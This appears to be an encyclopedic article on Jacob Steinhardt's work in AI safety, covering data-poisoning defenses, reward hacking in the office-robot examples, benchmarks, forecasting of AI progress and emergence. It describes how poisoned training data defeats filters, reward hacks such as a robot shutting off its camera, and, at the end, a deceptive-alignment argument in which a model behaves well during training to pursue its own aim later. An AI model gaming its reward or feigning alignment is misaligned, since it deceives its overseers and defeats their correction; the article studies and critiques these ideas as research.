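# Jacob Steinhardt on machine learning safety, forecasting AI progress and Transluce

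## From robust statistics to research agendas for AI safety, up to 2021

Jacob Steinhardt is a statistician and computer scientist who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Steinhardt studied at MIT as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate at Stanford under the machine learning researcher Percy Liang, worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and is now an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Since October 2024 Steinhardt has also run Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. These details come from SCAI's conference biography, *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). Steinhardt also spent time at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, according to an interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*. LawZero's biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*,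 credits Steinhardt with writing the field's foundational research roadmap and designing its most common benchmark. That credit is generous, since the roadmap had six authors and the benchmark seven, and others are listed first on both.

Most of this work starts from how developers build a machine learning model. They write an objective, a formula that scores the model's behaviour, and collect data. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the score on those data is about as good as it can get. Nothing in this procedure refers to what the developers actually want. For example, if a spam filter's objective counts every mistake equally, losing a job offer is scored no worse than letting through an advertisement. If spammers supplied some of the training messages and labelled them as harmless, the filter will learn to classify spam as harmless. More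 computing power won't fix a flawed objective or corrupted data.

### Learning from bad data

In several papers from his Stanford years, Steinhardt studied how much a program can still learn when some of its training examples are corrupt or chosen by an adversary.

Suppose nine people measure the temperature of a room and report 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. The mean and the median are both 20. If someone adds a false report of 1,000 degrees, the mean rises to 118 but the median stays at 20. Even with more false reports, the median stays between 18 and 22 as long as there are fewer false reports than honest ones. Statisticians call an estimate with this property robust.

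With one number per report, that is easy. A real dataset may have thousands of numbers per example, and honest examples then lie far from the average because their small deviations add up. If each of *d* numbers varies independently by about one unit, a typical honest example lies about √*d* units from the centre. An attacker can place fakes at the same distance, all on one side, and a distance check will not catch them. If the fakes are a fraction ε of the data, they shift the mean by about ε√*d*, which is three units for 10,000 numbers and 3% fakes. Taking the median of each number separately doesn't fix this, because every median shifts a little and those shifts add up too.

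Theorists, including Steinhardt, had found more sophisticated estimators. But in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out that such results hold for particular algorithms and are little help in predicting the error on a concrete dataset. They set out to compute that error. Data poisoning means adding false examples to the training data. If a system learns from its users, an attacker may only need to open an account to do this. In the paper's model, the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's whole method, and can add false examples amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data. The defender discards every example too far from the average of its class, then trains a simple classifier on the rest.

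The guarantee comes from a short argument. Loss is the penalty a model incurs for wrong or hesitant answers. For any model θ, let

*U*(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of θ on any example that would pass the filter.

The defender trains the model with the lowest total loss, so its loss on the training data is no higher than that of θ. No fake example can add more to θ's loss than the worst example the filter admits. The training loss therefore cannot exceed *U*(θ), whatever the attacker does. The researchers searched for the θ that minimizes this bound. Each step of the search finds the most damaging example the filter admits, and together these examples form an actual attack. When the damage from that attack comes close to the bound, the bound is tight. To extend the result to new data, the researchers had to assume that loss in training is close to loss in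 use, and that the filter does not distort the model by discarding unusual but honest examples.

On two image datasets, one of handwritten ones and sevens and one of dogs and fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with fakes amounting to 30% of the clean data. The certificate ruled out errors above 7% on the digits and 10% on the dogs and fish. On film reviews, however, fakes amounting to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which makes fakes harder to detect.

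Even the good results relied on a filter that used the true average of each class. A real defender has to estimate those averages from data that already contain the fakes. When the researchers accounted for this, 30% poison raised the error on ones and sevens from about 1% to 40%, because the fakes shifted the estimated averages and the filter then let worse fakes through. With 5% poison or less, the image datasets stayed safe.

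Steinhardt and colleagues said that the certificate is a tool for the design stage and guarantees nothing about a deployed system, since computing it requires clean data that the system's owner presumably lacks. It also requires a convex loss, which has no local minimum higher than the global one, and this excludes neural networks. The certificate covers only attacks on overall accuracy, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular person's application misjudged. A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported attacks that defeat defenses based on removing outliers.

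### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Poisoned data is a narrow case of training gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published a year before the certificates with Steinhardt as third author, lists a much wider range of problems. It covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. It illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a numerical reward.

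Two of their five problems come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its path, a *negative side effect*, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks. A penalty for breaking vases would not protect the other breakable things in the office. Penalising all change to the surroundings would make the robot resist changes that people make.

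*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera. The usual cause is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. For example, bleach consumption normally tracks how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

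In the third problem, *scalable oversight*, the designers could recognise good work but can't check it often. A careful inspection of the office takes hours, so training has to rely on quick signals such as visible dirt. The last two problems arise even with a correct objective. *Safe exploration* concerns experiments the robot should never try, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a robot trained on factory floors uses harsh chemicals in an office.

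This part of the agenda is closely related to Steinhardt's work in statistics. One standard remedy for distribution shift is to reweight the training examples. If factory scenes make up a tenth of the training data but half of what the robot will meet, each factory example counts five times. The method assumes that the same scene calls for the same action in both settings, and nobody can test that without labelled data from the new one. Amodei and colleagues thought this especially bad for safety, because the failure would go unnoticed. They wanted a model to do reasonably well in a new setting and also to detect when it was doing badly.

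*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that bad rewards were more than individual designers' mistakes, because hacks had turned up in so many fields and had general causes: agents see only part of the world, complicated systems have bugs, and learned rewards have blind spots. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided some early support by introducing small test environments for several of the problems. Standard agents learned to collect the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward departed from the designers' intention. The researchers had expected this, since nothing in the agents' algorithms dealt with the gap. The tests confirmed that the problems were real in miniature but showed little about how often they would arise in practice.

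### Four areas, five years later

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised the list. Dan Hendrycks was then at Berkeley, and Steinhardt was one of the four authors. They sorted the work into four areas:

- Robustness: withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring: detecting misuse, getting models to report their uncertainty honestly, and finding functions that nobody knew a model had.
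- Alignment: building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Reward hacking reappears here as "proxy gaming", and side effects as unintended consequences.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and rash decisions by governments.

Monitoring is the biggest change since 2016, and it reflects a change in the models. In 2016 researchers typically worried about an agent with a single task and a hand-written reward. By 2021 developers were training very large models on text from the internet and then discovering what they could do. The largest versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. Users of another model found that its pictures improved markedly if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to the request. Developers cannot guard against an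 ability they don't know about, so Hendrycks and colleagues proposed scanning models for hazardous abilities, and planting hidden functions to check whether the scans find them.

The new list also covered adversaries, whereas the 2016 agenda had dealt only with accidents and left security and abuse to neighbouring fields. The survey *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the two agendas as complementary and describes the newer one as broader, adding monitoring and systemic effects.

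Both lists could be criticized for turning every danger into a machine learning research problem. The clearest case is systemic safety, where the 2021 agenda proposes forecasting software to reduce the risk that leaders will blunder in a crisis. In the agenda's own best example, Boeing hurried to keep up with competitors, built the 737 MAX with unsafe design choices and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Better algorithms would not have removed that pressure. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) has a broader scope, with all four technical areas fitting into two of its ten problems. The others include unequal social impacts, international stability and social safety nets.

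Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They grant that "techno-solutionism has limitations", call policy work integral to safe deployment, and explain that they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. They also argue that regulators can set stricter standards once a solution is ready, and that safety features cost much less to add early in a design than later. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made a case that was more about method. They thought that arguing over superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, tended to produce imprecise speculation, whereas researchers could run experiments on a problem like a robot knocking over a vase. This seems right as a division of labour, but it fails if readers mistake the list of tractable problems for a full list of the dangers, and the name "systemic safety" makes that mistake easier.

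### Measuring what models can do

Alongside the agendas, Steinhardt worked with Hendrycks and others on measurement. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), which the two wrote with eleven colleagues, tested image classifiers under several kinds of distribution shift, including changes in artistic style and geography. No method they evaluated helped consistently across all of these shifts, which is evidence against treating robustness as a single property.

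The better-known products are two benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, MMLU. Students collected 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. To test GPT-3, the researchers showed it up to five solved examples and then a new question, and took the letter from A to D that it rated most probable as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing earns about 25%.

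The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about as well as guessing. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on question answering, scored 48.9%. Ordinary online workers scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly from exam statistics and partly by educated guess. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and in some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

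MATH is harder to pass by luck because a model must write out a final answer. A program checks whether it matches the correct one exactly, after allowing for trivial differences such as 0.5 and 1/2. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The researchers also gave 20 problems each to a few university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

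All these model scores are now out of date, and so is the forecast that came with them. The MATH team extrapolated the trend in model size and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach even 40%, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Steinhardt soon organised forecasts for both benchmarks.

Benchmarks put a safety researcher in an uncomfortable position because they measure how capable models are but can also help developers improve them faster. A hard, clean, automatically scored test gives a laboratory a useful target. This concern applies to MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released with a large collection of practice mathematics. They showed that training on this collection let a small model match one 130 times its size, and they called on the research community for algorithmic advances.

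The closest the 2021 agenda comes to a reply is a general argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that people can make models safer when they know what the models can do. Steinhardt said something similar in the AI2050 interview. He said that the pace of progress is hard to forecast, which matters for anyone trying to prepare, and that far fewer resources go into understanding models than into training them. This is a fair defence of publishing a test, but a much weaker one of publishing the training material. Hendrycks and colleagues also advised concentrating on abilities that could create or directly mitigate hazards, and competition algebra is not obviously one of these. It is unclear how much either benchmark sped up progress, since developers had many other reasons to want models that could do mathematics.

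## Forecasting AI progress, 2021 to 2023, and how the forecasts have fared

In August 2021, a few months after the release of MATH, Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict how quickly AI would improve. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. It covered MATH, MMLU and two computer vision benchmarks. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a model classifies small images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to cause mistakes.

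Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. The forecasters submitted probability distributions, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. On MATH, where the best model then scored 6.9%, their midpoints were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high. The first deadline passed ten months later.

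| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

A wrong midpoint is forgivable if the forecaster gave a wide range around it. Missing a 90% credible interval is worse, because the forecaster expected to miss it only one time in ten. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more of the intervals about 5% of the time. They weren't fully independent, since one advance in language models can raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the evidence that the crowd was overconfident is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

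Luck also played a part. The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematics, and Google announced it on the day of the deadline. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Neither low effort nor the limits of Hypermind's website explains the forecasters' miss on MATH, though the website may explain some of the miss on MMLU. The forecasters may not have tried hard, since between 60 and 70 people took part and the average payout was about $20 for each yearly question. The website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries, had not reached that limit on MATH, and thought the 50.3% result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a free choice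 of distribution. On MMLU he saw a 40% chance that the limit had made the difference. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026, made with software that had no such limit. Even for a date four years later, the group put only about a quarter of its probability above 50.3%.

One reader of the results suggested that a better starting point would be how fast scores rise on other new benchmarks. On Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so forecasters had reason to allow for a jump.

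Steinhardt found it worrying that the only shortfall was on adversarial CIFAR-10, the only one of the four benchmarks that measures a safety property. It might mean that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. A gap of 3.8 points on one test, inside the forecasters' interval, is weak evidence for that.

### The 2023 scores and the missing ones

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU and gave his reasons. By the end of June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 further trained on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile.

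Steinhardt's reasons were public, so he could check those too. He attributed roughly eight points of the gain on MATH to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest to GPT-4's size and more efficient training. He had listed most of these sources in advance but had forgotten that new models also train on more data. The breakdown is guesswork, since OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built GPT-4.

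Steinhardt gave first place to the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, and rated his own forecasts about equal. The AI experts came next, then the superforecasters (generalists with strong records) from a separate 2022 tournament. Hypermind's forecasters came last. They did better than Steinhardt on MATH, but their midpoint for MMLU was only 72.5%.

Steinhardt acknowledged that this ranking rests on two questions. The evidence for the middle of the ranking is even weaker. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so he judged its forecasts partly against newer ones from Metaculus. For instance, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. This gives reason to doubt the superforecasters, but it compares their forecast with another forecast rather than with the actual result.

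Steinhardt doesn't seem to have published an assessment of the forecasts for 2024 or 2025. From December 2023, his posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name jsteinhardt, are about other subjects. On MATH, at least, the forecast was clearly too low. By 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset, while the contest's midpoint forecast for the full benchmark was 52%.

The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores that other tournament and gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened. For MATH, this was 21.4% among experts and 9.3% among superforecasters, and for MMLU it was 25% and 7.2%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had assigned 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The forecasters were too optimistic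 about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### What GPT-2030 would look like

In his June 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt contrasted two ways to forecast. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's best system and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecast measures how fast the field has been moving, extends that rate, and then considers what might speed it up or slow it down. The last step matters because a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 scores on the MATH benchmark would have reached about 94% in 2023, far above the actual 69.6%.

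He applied the method to "GPT2030", a hypothetical successor to the large language models of the day. The essay's most striking number is how much work such a system could do. Whoever trains a model has enough computing power to run many copies of it afterwards, so the cost of training gives a minimum. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. One forward pass, a single run of the network that produces one token (a word or part of one), takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens:

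9 × 10¹¹ tokens ÷ 500 tokens a minute = 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years.

These are years of thinking around the clock, so they amount to several times as many ordinary working years.

For 2030, Steinhardt combined two forecasts and assumed a training run 33,000 times the size of GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for splitting training compute between a larger model and more data, the best model size grows with the square root of compute. Each forward pass would therefore need about 180 times as much compute, so 33,000 times the compute would allow about 180 times as many passes. GPT-3 had also been four times too large for its training compute, which adds a factor of four and brings the total to about 2.5 million years.

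Steinhardt then reduced the 180 to 100, mainly because developers might run out of good text, and gave a final estimate of 1.8 million years. The product of his figures, 3,400 × 4 × 100, is actually about 1.4 million, but the difference hardly matters because the middle 50% of his probability runs from 0.4 to 10 million years.

GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute in April 2023, close to human speed. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. He reasoned that customers would benefit little from going faster. An operator who wanted a faster model could spread each copy over many chips, which multiplies its speed by *k*² but divides total output by *k*. With *k* = 5, a model at five times human speed would reach 125 times. Companies now sell speed separately. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI introduced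 a mode in August 2026 that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times the standard rate.

Steinhardt also wrote that, at fivefold speed, GPT2030 could finish the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. This is harder to accept, because making each copy faster does not add computing power. If the computers took 1.2 years to train the model, as he assumed elsewhere in the essay, they would need another 1.2 years to do work that requires as much computation as the training. Tom Davidson, who had modelled how AI might speed up its own development, caught a related error in the 125-fold case, and Steinhardt corrected it.

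Copies of a model are identical, so they can pool what each one learns. A million copies working at human speed would gather a million days of experience every day, or around 2,500 years. One reader objected that this isn't comparable to 2,500 years of human study, because a person looks for gaps in their own knowledge and follows a question for months, while a chatbot learns from whatever its users ask. That seems right, and the figure is better understood as an amount of data.

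### How GPT-2030 compares with AI in late 2026

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. A researcher posting as xuan found this implausible. Experiments had shown transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, learning shortcuts instead of general methods, and xuan did not see how more data or computing power would fix that. Others replied that seven years was long enough to find better designs.

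Events have proved the sceptics wrong about mathematics. Steinhardt gave even odds that GPT2030 would beat the median mathematician at one university on five random theorems from a combinatorics journal. He had singled out mathematics because many copies of a model can work on it at once and a computer can check the result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

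AI systems have also become capable hackers earlier than forecast. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Several readers of Steinhardt's essay had argued that AI would help defenders more than attackers, since defenders could eventually prove their software secure. Anthropic has since described, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), how its Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. But other readers pointed out in 2023 that many people never install security fixes.

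Steinhardt thought autonomy would be the main bottleneck. He roughly guessed that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or redirect it. Models now often finish coding tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their success varies by type of task. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

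Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, had predicted that the abilities Steinhardt described for GPT2030 would arrive before 2030. He argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model would already speed it up substantially. He also expected that once models could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task, they would soon be able to work for weeks and months. One reply compared the model to an employee who could keep working alone but checks in every few days to stay in line with what the manager wants.

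Kokotajlo was right that 2030 was too late a date for mathematics and hacking, but it is less clear that he was right about the reason. Agents that complete nearly half of such research tasks must save their developers some time, but money and hardware also grew, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Language models as forecasters

Steinhardt also asked whether AI could do the forecasting. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of questions from forecasting tournaments. The best model got 65% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd. Steinhardt was senior author of a stronger attempt, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

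Their system works in three stages:

1. Retrieval: a language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for news archives. A second model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest.
2. Reasoning: models read the summaries, write out arguments and give a probability. The researchers had trained one of them on earlier answers that beat the human crowd.
3. Aggregation: the system combines the probabilities into a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

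The researchers tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions that had opened after the models' training data ended, and showed it only news from before each simulated forecast date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

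The best model without news scored 0.208, the full system 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149, so the system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd. It did slightly better than the crowd only when the crowd was unsure, putting the chance between 30% and 70%. On those forecasts, about half of the total, the system scored 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240. On the 22% that were also made early and with at least five relevant articles, it scored 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247. Even the larger lead is about the size of the statistical error, and all four scores are barely better than answering 50% every time. Averaging the system with the crowd gave a more useful result, a score of 0.146, which is slightly better than the crowd alone.

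*AIA Forecaster* (2025) later reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Metaculus doubted this finding in its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, because the comparison used questions whose answers were already known, and later information can leak into a search of old news. Halawi and colleagues' test carries some of the same risk, despite their precautions.

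Live contests avoid this problem, and there the gap has nearly closed. Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26 points, a difference that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found far too small to be statistically significant. Humans still took the top four individual places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

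The institute behind the 2022 tournament also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

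Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast much better than people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't on geopolitical questions, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and trained people are already near that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who discusses their prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, expected decisive evidence within two years.

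AI progress remains hard to predict for both human and AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Alexander counts this as one of a long run of underestimates, though some of the experts he consulted deny that there is a systematic pattern.

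## Essays and experiments on unexpected behaviour, 2022 to 2024

Forecasts of benchmark scores only cover abilities that somebody has already thought to measure. In January 2022, Steinhardt began a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*, about behaviour that future systems might show even though current ones don't. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that a change in quantity can produce something different in kind. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together.

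Steinhardt calls a qualitative change of this sort *emergence* and reserves *phase transition* for the sharp cases. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he gave four main examples from machine learning (ML):

- Cheaper storage made it practical for computers to learn from data, and by the 1990s this had become a leading approach to AI.
- Faster hardware let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods, which still do better when data and computing power are scarce.
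- GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. Its score on one translation test rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- In "grokking", a network trained on small mathematical problems got all its training examples right after 1,000 steps but almost every new problem wrong. After about 100,000 steps its accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

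Steinhardt dated these four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so by his dates, trends are breaking more and more often. Most ML researchers predict the future by extending current trends, and if they extended this one too, they should expect that method to fail. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, especially since recent ones come to mind more easily. Steinhardt admitted both problems in a footnote and offered to bet on more phase transitions. His more modest claim, that scale has repeatedly produced abilities nobody designed, doesn't depend on the dates.

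### Engineering and Philosophy

The series contrasts two ways of thinking about the risks. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophy approach starts from very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

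Engineers and philosophers both worry about misaligned objectives, but engineers cite Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers argue from concepts and take the threat to human survival more seriously. They disagree more about distribution shift. Philosophers tend to expect more data to fix a self-driving car's mistakes, but they worry about situations in which people can't supply the right answer even in principle.

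Steinhardt came from the Engineering side. He now thought that most ML researchers badly underrated Philosophy, that philosophers underrated data, and that nobody had a single good approach.

One reader objected that all the evidence for phase transitions had come from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming Philosophy was superior. He thought the default in ML was 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, recommended moving closer to 50-50, and put himself at 70-30 "since I love data". This addresses the charge of overclaiming but doesn't answer the reader's question. The four examples show that extrapolation misses things, but they aren't evidence that thought experiments would catch what it misses.

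### Sharp transitions and the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a more technical objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model gets steadily better at each digit, but a graph of its score on whole answers looks flat and then rises steeply.

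According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, nobody had reported emergence in large vision models, which researchers usually score with less harsh metrics. When Schaeffer applied a harsher metric to a vision model, a jump appeared there too.

Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar benchmark using continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still turned sharply upward once training loss fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks with discontinuities, such as modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported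 that several continuous statistics changed abruptly at the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. That result concerns longer training of small models, so it provides little evidence about what happens when developers build bigger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

The metric argument is a stronger objection to phase transitions than to emergence. A model that gets 59% of its sums right is useful in ways that one scoring 3% is not, even if accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly, and Steinhardt had always allowed that emergence could be gradual. But if some underlying measure rises smoothly, a careful forecaster could predict the change, which weakens his claim that extrapolation defeats itself. The forecaster would still have to choose the right measure before the ability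 appeared.

### Several anchors at once

If current trends aren't enough, a forecaster needs other starting points. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) calls these anchors, meaning classes of things that resemble future AI closely enough to support predictions. Good forecasters usually average over several such classes, so Steinhardt published rough weights for his own:

| Anchor | Weight |
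|---|---|
| Current ML | 4 |
| Complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems | 3 |
| Thought experiments | 2 |
| Evolution by natural selection | 0.5 |
| The economy | 0.4 |
| Human beings | 0.3 |
| Companies | 0.2 |
| Biological systems | 0.2 |
| Animals other than humans | 0.1 |

Humans rank low partly because they are a single example. Steinhardt thought a ratio of 1:2 between current ML and thought experiments was as defensible as his own 2:1, but that 5:1 in either direction was not. If one of the top three suggests a hypothesis and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it.

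A reader doubted that such weights mean much without a specific question, since future AI may resemble humans in some ways but not others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions were better, but thought the numbers would reveal strong disagreements that people had not stated.

### Deceptive alignment

In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), Steinhardt worked through a thought experiment in which a model is a perfect optimizer with its own aim, but its developers reward something else. After each action, training adjusts the model towards the rewarded behaviour. If the model pursues its own aim immediately, it gains a little, but training soon changes its behaviour. If it values later gains almost as much as immediate ones, it does better to give the developers exactly what they want until training ends. It loses little by holding back for 1,000 rounds of training if a million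 rounds of use will follow.

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves as intended in training so that it can pursue a different aim later. During training, its actions look the same as those of a model that shares the developers' aim.

Steinhardt's first reaction was that ML systems just don't work this way. The story requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and the models of the time were bad at both. But those abilities are useful for many tasks, so they could emerge without anyone designing them, and he came to discount that objection. He had four better reasons for doubt:

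1. It isn't clear why the model would acquire a separate aim in the first place. A deceptive model scores perfectly in training, but so does an aligned one.
2. A reward is simpler than a plan for getting it, and models typically learn it faster. A model able to plan far ahead would already have a good idea of what its developers want.
3. A misaligned model probably wouldn't be maximizing any explicit reward. Most agents, including people, don't.
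4. Deceptive alignment is a specific, complicated story about the future, and such stories are almost always wrong.

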